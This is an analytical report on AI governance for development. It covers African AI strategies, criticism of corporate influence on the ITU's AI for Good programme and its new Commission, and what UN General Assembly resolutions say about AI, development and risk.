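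Several of the strategy's proposals would nevertheless be useful against larger dangers. These include a regional ethics board to review plans for novel, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies, a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference on the subject, and research into long-term risks. The strategy also warns that military AI could help cause a conflict by wrongly predicting one, as each side responds to the other's preparations. It cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control.

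The African Union's strategy takes its list of security threats, which includes cyberattacks and failures in critical infrastructure, from a British government paper that accompanied a discussion of the most advanced AI models. The strategy, which UNESCO helped to write, thus draws on both of the competing UN narratives, one about development and the other about dangerous AI.

The Kenyan strategy covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, and proposes frameworks for AI risk and safety. It also cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments meeting in Britain in 2023 warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. It describes the declaration as a call to identify risks and base policy on them, but omits the warning about catastrophic harm. Because the strategy cites the declaration, the omission is closer to sidelining than to ignorance. The reason for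 it is less clear, but people interviewed for the strategy wanted to "define AI safety in the context of the Global South", which suggests that they had other dangers in mind.

According to its summary, Rwanda's AI policy relies on ethical guidelines, and officers who promote them, to address risk. The policy does not mention loss of control, but this is weak evidence of what Rwanda's government thinks now, because the cabinet approved the policy five months after the release of ChatGPT and drafting had started earlier.

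### What had become of the plans by 2026

Rwanda has the clearest record of new money and institutions. In April 2025 the Gates Foundation promised $7.5 million over three years for a hub in Kigali to help AI projects grow. By October the hub's funding had reached 25 billion Rwandan francs (about $17 million), according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). Officials expected the first applications to be working in 2026. The hub's funding would equal more than a fifth of the policy's original cost, though nobody has shown that it pays for the same activities.

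Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026 (KT Press, *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency*, 2026). The country's 2023 policy had recommended a smaller office inside the ICT ministry within the policy's first year. The cabinet said the new agency is meant to support digital transformation and economic growth. The government has also announced a target for AI to contribute up to 6 per cent of GDP, according to the International Science Council (2026). The African Union's strategy, citing PwC, gives the same share as AI's potential contribution to the whole continent's economy, though this may be a coincidence.

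Rwanda has also written innovation-focused public procurement into law, so that the state can be an early customer for new technology. KT Press warns that this could lock the government into one supplier, or pay for projects that never become viable businesses. The OECD lists the AI policy as not yet evaluated, and the office that is supposed to evaluate it was also supposed to carry it out. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) reviews a course that Rwanda had chosen three years earlier, and praises the Kigali centre as a sign of the country's commitment to global partnerships. Rwanda now has a role in the international organizations' own work too, since President Kagame co-chairs the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission.

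Kenya's strategy runs until 2030 and has a set of indicators for each theme, which the OECD describes as the basis for monitoring. Its largest named investment is a $1 billion commitment that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 made before the strategy, for a green data centre, local language models and related projects. The strategy aims for digital independence but counts on these two foreign companies for a sum nearly as large as its own estimated cost.

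The African Union set aside 2025 and 2026 for raising money, creating an advisory board and helping members write their own strategies. It plans to review progress in 2027 and begin the core projects in 2028, which leaves about two years for most of the work before the strategy and the SDGs are both due.

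## Who decides what counts as good, and who gains?

African governments worry in their AI strategies about depending on foreign companies. The main academic criticism of AI for social good, the wider movement that applies AI to social problems, is that it deepens this dependence while looking like charity. Iazzolino and Stremlau argue in *AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (2024) that Google, Meta, Microsoft and other large American technology companies are using the movement to turn development into a source of rents, meaning income earned by controlling something others need rather than by making something better or cheaper.

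### How development could become a source of rents

Iazzolino and Stremlau start from an observation by Tania Murray Li, an anthropologist who studied development in Indonesia. She wrote that experts who set out to improve a society mostly describe its problems in technical terms and leave out who owns what and who has power over whom. How a problem is described also determines which experts a government calls in. Officials who think of hunger as a failure to predict harvests need satellite images and data scientists. If they think of it as a matter of land ownership or food prices, they have to confront landowners or traders, and a technology company has little to offer.

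A government that accepts the technical description needs data, cloud computing and software, which only a few companies can supply on a large scale. These companies become harder to regulate or replace as ministries come to rely on them. They also influence the rules through industry groups such as the GSMA, which represents mobile operators and advises regulators on digital development. Somebody has to decide what data to collect about poor people, who may keep it and who may profit from it. These decisions are easy to overlook when collecting the data seems like a neutral first step towards helping people. Iazzolino and Stremlau describe this as taking the politics out of data collection. Critics use the word "technosolutionism" for the broader habit of treating social and political problems as if technology could solve them.

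The evidence comes from more than 30 interviews with donors, officials, aid workers and company executives between 2017 and 2022, held in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, and remotely in the United States and Europe. Interviews are a good way to learn how companies approach governments, but the claim about rents also needs evidence on contracts, prices and profits. Kenya's reliance on Microsoft and G42 looks like the dependence that the critics describe. But the insolvency of the company behind Rwanda's digital health service, Babyl, suggests that a company can make a country dependent on it without making money.

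The critics also object to the word "good", which makes a project awkward to oppose. Mirca Madianou, a media scholar who studies humanitarian work, described AI for social good in 2021 as a "top-down approach that presupposes what good is". In an essay for the website ICTworks, Iazzolino similarly writes that people know "development" is a political term and argue about it, whereas "social good" makes political questions look technical.

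The ITU can justify its definition of good better than most companies can, because it draws on the SDGs, which governments negotiated and published, and not just on a sponsor's preference. But the SDGs don't specify which of their 169 targets should come first, or what to do when an AI system helps with one target and hinders another. Critics want to know who makes those choices.

### Mainframes, laptops and mobile phones

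Hopes for computers in development are much older than AI for Good. According to Iazzolino and Stremlau, foreign companies sold large computers to African governments long before anyone presented the machines as a means of development. Nigeria used them for its census and Kenya for its payroll. In South Africa, the anti-apartheid activist Richard Knight reported in 1986 that American computer companies had supplied equipment that directly strengthened the apartheid system. These states bought the computers and used them for whatever aims they had.

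In the 1990s, donors took up the idea of a "digital divide", the gap in internet access between rich and poor countries. The researcher Richard Heeks later described this as matching digital technology, which lacked a purpose, with development goals, which lacked a means of delivery. Companies were still marginal, supporting charities such as Computer Aid, which from 1996 sent refurbished British computers to schools and other organizations. By 2005, the year of the One Laptop per Child project, companies had become more visible. That year, Microsoft and the Canadian and Swiss aid agencies launched Telecentre.org to spread public internet access.

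In 2004 the business scholar C. K. Prahalad gave companies a commercial reason to take part in development by popularizing the idea that the three billion people living on less than $2 a day were a market, which he called the "bottom of the pyramid". Mobile phones seemed to prove him right. African subscriptions rose from 87 million in 2005 to 700 million in 2012, and mobile money, which lets people send and store money by phone, became popular in Kenya and then spread across the continent. When governments adopted the SDGs in 2015, they asked private investors to help pay for them.

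Iazzolino and Stremlau see AI for social good as the latest stage of this history, alongside the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the World Economic Forum's name for a transformation of the economy through AI and other new technologies. The Forum's ideas have reached Rwanda, where its centre in Kigali helped with the country's AI policy.

The same history also provides the best argument against the critics. Hundreds of millions of Africans got mobile phones because they found them useful, and the companies that sold the phones made a profit. That profit alone doesn't show that anyone lost. Whether customers can leave matters more. A person who dislikes one mobile network can often change to another, but a health ministry that has built its records around one company's cloud and AI model may find switching much harder.

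### Refugees, data and colonialism

Madianou's argument comes from humanitarian work, where people have the least power to refuse. Aid agencies register refugees by fingerprint or iris scan. This can make the agencies more accountable to their donors, but a leak could expose refugees to the people they fled from. According to the summary of her work in *Giving by Taking Away* (Magalhães and Couldry, 2021), Madianou attributes the practice to donors who want audits, agencies that want simple solutions to complicated situations, and governments that want to identify people they consider dangerous. She argues that agencies collect some of the data to justify funding for aid projects rather than to help refugees. She calls the result "technocolonialism" because it renews poor countries' old dependence on rich ones.

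Magalhães and Couldry extend the criticism to companies. They examined 18 projects in which Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or IBM, alone or with partners, used data to help vulnerable people. They looked for common assumptions about social good in web pages, legal filings, academic articles and patent applications. They concluded that the companies understood social good as "datafied, probabilistic, and profitable", meaning that it depended on turning people's lives into data, worked by estimating probabilities, and could make money.

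One of their examples is Google's 2019 report on applications to its AI for Social Good funding competition. Google described the difficulty of collecting large amounts of data from vulnerable people as a barrier for charities that want to use AI, because such people often move around, are sensitive about privacy and are less likely to work in the formal economy. A refugee who avoids giving her details to strangers may be acting sensibly, but her caution appears as an obstacle in a report on how to use more AI. Google also advised organizations to consider privacy and security risks before sharing data.

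Magalhães and Couldry's choice of cases weakens part of their conclusion. They looked for projects based on data, so it isn't surprising that the projects treated social good as something that requires data, and they acknowledge that this finding could seem circular. They left out the same companies' ordinary donations to schools and disaster relief. They also relied on what companies chose to publish and couldn't independently check how the projects worked. Their finding that companies expect to profit is more informative, because their selection of cases didn't guarantee it.

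Their wider framework is "data colonialism", a theory Couldry developed with Ulises Mejias. It holds that companies are reorganizing social life to extract as much valuable data from it as possible, much as colonial powers extracted land, labour and minerals. Other scholars had used the term as a metaphor, but in *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research*, Couldry and Mejias (2022) ask what follows if colonial extraction is a real feature of the data economy.

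One weakness of the comparison with colonialism is that a company that copies a patient's record, unlike a colonial power that took a farm, leaves the patient with the record and perhaps with a better diagnosis. Colonial rule also rested on armies. Defenders of the theory can reply that people still lose control, because the company can use their data to set prices or make decisions about them that they can't see or contest. Magalhães and Couldry write that the process isn't confined to poor countries, and they cite American welfare systems in which faulty software has kept people from getting benefits. Including such cases broadens their complaint about corporate power but makes the word "colonialism" less precise.

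African governments have responded with laws that require companies to store data locally and with publicly funded AI research centres, according to an ICTworks synopsis of Iazzolino and Stremlau's article. Complete independence is difficult even for people who call for it. For example, Masakhane, an organization based in South Africa that campaigns to decolonize AI, gets money from Google.

### The dispute at the 2025 summit

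In July 2025 Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, presented these criticisms at AI for Good, though with some difficulty. The ITU had invited her to give a keynote, which she called "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". By her account, she sent the organizers an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead.

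Birhane (2025) writes in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* that two hours before the talk, the organizers told her they had flagged it and that it needed substantial changes. She could either switch to an interview on stage without slides or remove the material they objected to, and she chose to remove material. For the next hour they went through the slides together, deleting every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and replacing "genocide" with "war crimes". One slide on the subject remained, with the words "No AI for War Crimes", and Birhane refused to remove it. The organizers told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later, shortly before she went on.

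According to Coda Story, the ITU said that speakers were free to give their own opinions on technology's place in society, but did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her afterwards or apologized. The official video lacks the first five or six minutes of her talk, and she says the organizers gave no reason. The detailed account is hers alone, but she published both versions of the slides, and the ITU did not contradict her when it had the chance.

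Birhane concluded that the ITU was protecting business, in particular Microsoft, Google and Meta. But the words she says were cut named a war and the parties to it, while most of her criticism of companies stayed in. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she accuses Microsoft and Google of working with governments that enable war crimes, and she says that Microsoft fired people who objected. The ITU is an organization of states, Israel is one of its members, and UN officials are often nervous about accusations against a member. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that the ITU defers to governments than that it defers to sponsors. The two motives are hard to separate, because the companies' contracts with governments were part of what she was criticizing.

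Most of the talk was about whether AI can solve social problems at all. Birhane said that using existing AI to tackle complex historical and political issues was like building with rotting wood and expecting a palace. Her best example was Smart Check, a program Amsterdam built to assess eligibility for welfare. The city left out names, ages, nationalities and postcodes, used only 15 criteria and invited outsiders to criticize the design. In her view the city "did everything right", but it still had to halt the project. She also cited a test in which AI models judged the writer of a sentence intelligent if it was in standard English, but lazy and stupid if it was in another dialect. She described the poorly paid workers, many in the Global South, who label data and filter disturbing content.

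Amsterdam's failure is a good reason to doubt that careful design can make any welfare algorithm fair. It is less relevant to tools that analyse brain scans or find villages without a mobile signal. The field trials in Nigeria and Kenya found modest gains in English scores and in clinical notes. Her figure for the share of the world's energy that data centres would need, about 4.5 per cent, is also higher than the projection the ITU uses.

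Birhane called on the UN to end partnerships with companies whose contracts support war crimes, and on governments to regulate large cloud services as technology with both civilian and military uses. She also asked the ITU to make more room for criticism and to stop measuring success by attendance or the number of chief executives who come. She called being allowed to speak "a good start". In a later interview in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she argued that hunger and violence against women are political problems that no technology can solve.

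### Counting the speakers

According to a count Birhane published with her account of the dispute, 37 of the 82 speakers on the summit's Centre Stage in 2025 came from industry (45.1 per cent), five from academia (6.1 per cent) and three from civil society organizations (3.7 per cent). She described the industry presence as overwhelming.

The lab took the speakers' affiliations from the event website. The other 37 speakers, whom she doesn't break down, probably came mostly from governments and UN bodies. She doesn't explain how the lab classified a professor who also runs a company, or whether it counted people who only moderated a panel. The count covers one stage in one year, leaving out the summit's workshops and smaller sessions, and it gives a five-minute welcome the same weight as a keynote. A speaker's employer is also an imperfect guide to what the speaker will say.

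These gaps matter less than they might because industry had more than twelve speakers for every one from civil society, and reclassifying a few people would still leave a large difference. Birhane's conclusion that industry defines what "good" means at the summit is harder to support, since more than half of the speakers came from elsewhere. The ITU chooses the programme, and companies also pay for much of the event. *Funding AI for Good* (2025) cites several studies in which funders influenced the direction, design and priorities of projects meant for social good, though none of them shows that sponsors chose the speakers in Geneva.

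### A commission of chief executives

A year later, the ITU gave companies a more formal role. In early July 2026 it announced the AI for Good Global Commission, with 44 founding members. Its co-chairs are President Kagame and Marc Benioff of Salesforce, a business software company, and its vice-chair is the ITU's Bogdan-Martin. Members meet once a year at the summit and issue "calls to action" on public trust in AI, access to it, and its use on global problems, but the Commission does not make rules.

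ITEdgeNews published the full list of founding members. Twenty-seven of them come from companies, including two investment firms, and another heads the GSMA, so business holds 28 of the 44 seats. Eight members represent governments, and six represent international organizations such as UNESCO, UNDP and the African Union. Only two come from non-profits, and none from a university.

| Sector | Centre Stage speakers, 2025 | Founding members of the Commission, 2026 |
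|---|---|---|
| Industry | 37 (45.1%) | 28 (63.6%) |
| Academia | 5 (6.1%) | 0 |
| Civil society or non-profits | 3 (3.7%) | 2 (4.5%) |
| Everyone else | 37 (45.1%) | 14 (31.8%) |

The two non-profit members are Jesper Brodin and Father Eric Salobir. Brodin chairs The B Team, a group of business leaders, and advises the IKEA Foundation. Salobir, a Catholic priest, runs the Human Technology Foundation. These organizations are unlike the groups that usually speak for civil society at the UN, and neither man comes from an organization for refugees, workers, patients or others whom an AI system might harm.

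The 28 business members have varied interests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are members, but OpenAI and Meta are not. A large group comes from telecommunications, including Bharti, MTN, Orange, Vodafone and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. The ITU has always worked with companies of this kind. Others make steel, cheese or medicines, or deliver parcels, and will probably buy AI rather than supply it. The critics' picture of a few technology giants fits only part of this membership. But the buyers are also large companies, and their interests may differ from their employees'.

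During the summit, 37 organizations and 11 individuals wrote to Bogdan-Martin, though one Chilean group seems to be listed twice. Most of the organizations come from Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the complaint did not come mainly from rich countries. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) praises the ITU's leadership on AI and then appeals to its history. The ITU has spent more than two decades promoting the World Summit on the Information Society's principle that governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society should all take part in governing the internet. The signatories found the Commission hard to reconcile with that principle.

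The signatories asked for independent civil society and academic members, a regular way to bring outside expertise into the Commission's work, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the Panel and the Dialogue. They complained that international bodies too often invite civil society only to observe, or to comment after others have set the priorities. *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), a notice dated 9 July from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), gives the number of signatories as "over 45".

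Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, said it was practical to include such groups because they often work with marginalized people and so are the quickest to hear from those whom AI harms. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which reports her comment, also quotes Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group. Coppi said the summit had spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good". Access Now planned a rival event for the following week, called "Not AI for Good".

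The ITU does not appear to have answered the letter publicly, but it did change its website. On 30 June, AI for Good described the Commission as a group of leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". By 19 August, it had removed "civil society" and added that new commissioners would join and broaden the Commission's "stakeholder perspectives". The edit made the description more accurate without changing the membership. The added line could be a promise to meet the signatories' main request, though the ITU doesn't seem to have named any new members.

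### The case for having companies in the room

Private companies own most of the leading AI models and the computing power that runs them. A commission of professors and campaigners could recommend cheap AI for rural clinics, but it couldn't lower prices or build data centres. Benioff told Axios, in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), that the Commission would bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". Axios doubted that such a mixed group could agree on much, but thought it might have the most success with access, since 2.2 billion people are still offline. Inviting mobile operators makes sense for that task.

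The lack of binding rules also helps the ITU's case. Tomas Lamanauskas, the agency's deputy head, said at the 2026 summit that binding global frameworks on AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. He said this leaves national rules that apply worldwide and company policies that cover users wherever they live. If a company's policy is the only protection a user in Togo will get, somebody from Togo should have a chance to question the company about it, and Togo's digital minister can do so on the Commission.

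Poor countries are better represented on the Commission than on most corporate boards. Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo hold four of the eight government seats. In *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*, Whitehead (2026) counts eight African seats in total. Six belong to members representing African governments, African companies or the African Union, so his count probably also includes the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization and the Egyptian head of UNESCO.

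Staying away from AI also has risks. Around the opening day of the 2025 summit, Khene and Zaber (2025) warned in *Beyond digital rights* that development workers who only react to AI leave its direction to technology companies and powerful governments. A longer analysis from their institute, IDS's *Beyond digital rights*, reports that AI can help cities in the Global South make decisions, such as how to manage urban services using unconventional data. It also finds that donors neglect public AI strategies and systems that serve local interests. Khene and Zaber share the critics' worry about outside control, but their position leads to more involvement with AI.

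None of this explains why business needs 28 seats. The ITU could add ten academics and campaigners without removing any companies, and the Commission would still have the people it needs to discuss prices and networks. Its official scope already includes one of the critics' main concerns. The ITU's *Strategic Overview* for the AI for Good Global Commission lists, among the questions to explore, how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. A recommendation that cost some members money, such as making it easy for governments to move their data to another supplier, would be good evidence that the companies aren't in control.

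The ITU used this model in 2010, when it set up the Broadband Commission with UNESCO to promote internet access. About a quarter of the world's people are still offline, as Stokel-Walker points out, though nobody knows how many would be offline without the commission. The ITU can also point to Partner2Connect, a separate coalition for expanding internet access, which passed its $100 billion target in July 2026, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

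### Why many critics also distrust talk of catastrophe

People who dislike AI for Good because of corporate power are often opponents of those who fear an AI catastrophe, even though both want limits on the same companies. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands.

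Part of the reason is the same argument about expertise that Iazzolino and Stremlau make about development. If the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control, the people who understand it best are likely to work for the companies that build such systems, and a refugee or a warehouse worker has little to add. Melamed and Ladd, in their paper for the UN Foundation, note that in the narrative of existential risk, the companies themselves would often control frontier development. A critic of corporate power would say this lets the companies causing the problem manage the solution. Strict licensing could also protect today's leading companies from new competitors, including any in the Global South.

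The two groups also tend to disagree about the technology. Birhane's talk was largely about AI that doesn't work as advertised, such as a supposedly automated product that relied on engineers in India. Someone who sees AI this way will probably take a warning about superhuman machines as more advertising. AI has become far more capable since her talk, which weakens this part of the criticism. The argument about who owns and controls AI still applies when AI works well, and may become stronger as it improves.

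Distrusting the people who give a warning doesn't show that the warning is false. AI companies may exaggerate the danger of their products to benefit themselves, but the products may still be dangerous. Many people who worry about catastrophe have no stake in an AI company and want the companies stopped rather than trusted.

The Commission could satisfy either the signatories of the open letter or people worried about catastrophic risk, and leave the other group just as unhappy. The signatories mention international security, but their detailed list of concerns covers subjects such as children's rights, privacy, discrimination, labour and the environment. If the ITU gave them ten seats, the Commission might still never discuss an AI-assisted biological attack. The Strategic Overview covers "unintended consequences" and the effect of AI on human judgement, but doesn't mention catastrophic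 risk. If the ITU added that subject and kept the same members, people worried about catastrophe would have reason to be pleased, but the signatories would object that companies were now deciding what counts as dangerous as well as what counts as good.

Some proposals would suit both. Nur Laiq, quoted in *ReGroup*, a newsletter on multilateral affairs from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, wants the UN to work with people in Silicon Valley who are deeply concerned about safety. Laiq wants this done under strict rules on transparency and conflicts of interest, so that companies don't capture the institution. The ITU publishes what each sponsor pays. It could also ask the Commission's members to declare what their companies stand to gain from each call to action.

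## What have UN member states agreed in writing about AI, development and risk?

Between March 2024 and August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted four texts by consensus that together set out what governments have agreed about civilian AI. In all four, governments treat development as a main purpose of international work on AI. The texts are not binding, but UN agencies cite such texts as mandates, as AI for Good does on its website.

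### A definition of safety that includes development

The United States proposed the first text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). American diplomats consulted more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The draft had 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China. When it was adopted on 21 March 2024, it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

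The title ends with "for sustainable development", and the preamble makes development part of the definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. Such systems have to be reliable, explainable, inclusive, respectful of human rights and "sustainable development oriented". The definition does not mention how much harm a system could do, so it sets the same criteria for a biased hiring tool and a system that could help someone make a biological weapon.

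The preamble's list of dangers has a similar emphasis, starting with slower progress on the SDGs and wider digital divides. It continues with bias, discrimination, unreliable information and loss of privacy, and ends with accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The last item could include an AI-assisted attack, though governments wrote nothing about how large such an attack might be.

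In the first operative paragraph, governments resolve to close the AI divide. In the next, they say the standard for safe AI should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation. They later encourage testing before release, ways for outsiders to report faults and incidents, and better physical security for AI systems. People worried about catastrophic risk often ask for the same measures, but governments only encourage them here, in line with each country's priorities. The firmest request is that states stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

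The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. She gave the example of deepfakes that distort political debate. The word "existential" does not appear in the resolution.

### China's resolution on capacity-building

China proposed the next text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It had more than 140 sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024 with American support. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and described the American one as "more general".

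In the preamble, governments call poverty the greatest global challenge and warn that developing countries could fall further behind in AI. They endorse "artificial intelligence for good for all", which is close to the name of the ITU's programme. They say less about risk than in the American text, recognizing that improper or malicious use "could pose potential risks and challenges" without listing any. They repeat most of the American definition of safe AI but leave out its references to privacy and sustainable development.

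The resolution encourages richer countries to offer training, joint research and technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no country is obliged to transfer anything. It encourages developing countries to use the UN's help, including to write national AI strategies. UNESCO and UNDP can therefore point to an agreed text, backed by both great powers, when they offer a ministry such help.

In the resolution, which is about helping poor countries, governments also call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This also served China in a dispute with the United States. Fu used the occasion to criticize a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, saying the rule did not foster such an environment.

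### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*. Digital Watch's *Opening & Plenary segment* (2024) reports that the UN General Assembly adopted both texts despite some initial opposition.

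The Compact covers digital policy in general. The first of its five objectives is to close digital divides and speed up progress on the SDGs, and the fifth is about the international governance of AI. In the introduction, governments recognize that new technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This wording is broader than anything in the two earlier resolutions and could include catastrophe. But in the next sentence, governments say they want to reduce risks in ways that advance development and human rights.

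The opening of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* refers to "rising catastrophic and existential risks". Governments were describing the state of the world, not AI, but the passage shows that they will accept the words "catastrophic" and "existential" in a consensus text.

The Compact's most important decision on AI was to create the Panel and the Dialogue. It left most of the details to later negotiations.

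### How the Dialogue got its purpose

Costa Rica and Spain led those negotiations, and the president of the UN General Assembly submitted the final draft. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the Panel's members serve for three years and publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year.

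Neither development nor safety appears in the title or the preamble, apart from a reference to the Compact. Under paragraph 4, governments and others are to use the Dialogue to discuss AI governance "with a view to enabling artificial intelligence to contribute to" the SDGs and to closing digital divides. The paragraph then lists seven subjects for discussion. The first is the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and another is human oversight. Development is therefore the purpose of the Dialogue, while safety is one of the subjects to be discussed. A government could raise loss of human control under either safe AI or human oversight, but the mandate does not require anyone to do so.

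The venues fit this purpose. The resolution schedules the 2026 Dialogue alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva and the 2027 Dialogue alongside a UN forum in New York on science and technology for the SDGs.

In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarized ideas from the first consultations. The Scientific Panel on AI would anticipate where AI was going, give early warnings about fast-changing technologies, and study gaps in capacity-building. Exploring how AI could help the SDGs was one of several proposed functions of the Global Dialogue, and it was still one of several in March, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

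The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows that by 4 June, the SDGs and digital divides had become the purpose of the whole Dialogue. The early warnings and the research on capacity-building were gone, and "capacity gaps" was a two-word item in the list of subjects. The United Nations' draft of 24 June expanded that item into a clause on computing power, skills and access to AI, which takes up 41 words in the adopted text. It also added a paragraph on capacity-building. The item on safe AI stayed at ten words, and the early warnings did not return.

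This is some evidence that development sidelined severe risks, because development became more prominent while a useful safety function was removed. But negotiators cut the Panel's early warnings and its research on capacity-building at about the same time, which suggests that they were shortening its mandate. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June version gave fewer details about both bodies. The February paper and the June and July drafts never used the words "catastrophic" or "existential", so negotiators did not delete a passage about catastrophe from one version to the next. The Panel can still publish a brief on any theme it considers necessary, including a new danger.

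Governments also weakened the Dialogue's intended outcome. The draft of 24 June provided for a further resolution on AI governance. The United Nations' draft of 17 July replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. In the adopted text, the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Compact.

### What the exclusion of military AI removes

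All four texts exclude military AI, and resolution 79/325 also limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The texts therefore do not cover some of the most serious dangers, such as the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Governments discuss some military uses elsewhere, including in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons that Fu mentioned in July 2024.

The Panel and the Dialogue may still deal with some of the dangers that people fear, because the exclusion covers only military AI. For example, a terrorist could use a commercial chatbot to plan a biological attack, or a company could lose control of a civilian system. It will be harder to decide what is excluded when armed forces and businesses use the same model.

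### Counting the words

The table shows how often a few terms appear in the three resolutions, including their titles. It omits the Compact because that document covers many subjects besides AI.

| Term | US-led, March 2024 | China-led, July 2024 | 79/325, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sustainable Development Goals" | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| "Capacity" or "capacities", meaning skills and resources | 11 | 23 | 6 |
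| "Safe, secure and trustworthy" | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| "Risk" or "risks" | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| "Safety" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Catastrophic" or "existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The United States named the SDGs four times as often as China did. Demands from poor countries on reluctant rich ones therefore can't be the only reason these texts use development language. The single use of "safety" refers to people's safety online.

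The count is a poor guide to how seriously governments took a subject. The American resolution is longer than the others, and it repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" so often that the phrase is mainly a label for AI that governments approve of. The table omits "development" because the word often means building software. One paragraph on testing before release could do more to prevent catastrophe than ten mentions of existential risk. The zeros do show that none of these resolutions names catastrophic risk from AI as a shared concern.

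### What the advisory body wrote

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society but served as individuals. They didn't need to win votes, so they were freer than negotiators to discuss extreme outcomes. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out three days before leaders adopted the Compact, but many of its ideas had probably reached negotiators earlier through an interim report and regular briefings.

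The advisers wrote that some of the people they consulted feared "even extinction". They didn't know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and focused on near-term opportunities and risks. They decided against recommending an international AI agency for now. But they compared AI with the weapons technologies that had led to international controls, and wrote that it might later require monitoring, verification, enforcement and emergency responses. Resolution 79/325 has no such plan for stronger powers if the danger grows.

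The advisory body also commissioned a poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. The experts rated how worried they were that different harms would become much worse in the next 18 months. Of those polled, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to information, such as disinformation, and 72 per cent about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Only 42 per cent had the same level of concern about unintended actions by AI systems, including loss of human control. The short time frame probably lowered that figure, and AI agents were much weaker then.

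The advisers were also more cautious than governments about what AI could do for development. They called it "no panacea" and wanted specialists to rigorously check claims about its benefits.

| Advisory body's proposal | What governments had agreed by August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Panel with an annual report | Accepted |
| Quarterly digests on AI for the SDGs, and extra reports on new risks | Thematic briefs, if the Panel considers them necessary |
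| Dialogue twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks | Once a year, with no meeting set aside for risks |
| Voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents at the Dialogue | Not in resolution 79/325 |
| Global fund for AI | A request in the Compact for options for voluntary financing |
| Network of centres offering training, computing power and data | Encouragement to UN agencies to help within their existing resources |

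Governments did not agree to a yearly meeting on risks or to incident reports, which together would have given severe dangers a regular place on the agenda. They also didn't create the fund or the network, which would have benefited poor countries most. Negotiators seem to have weakened proposals that would cost money or create obligations, whether they concerned safety or development. According to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), the Dialogue itself received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

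### Why development language wins votes

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that often negotiates together, now has more than 130 members. Most resolutions need only a simple majority, so a united Group can pass or defeat almost any of them. The sponsor of an AI resolution therefore needs to offer these countries something, and help with skills and computing power is an obvious choice.

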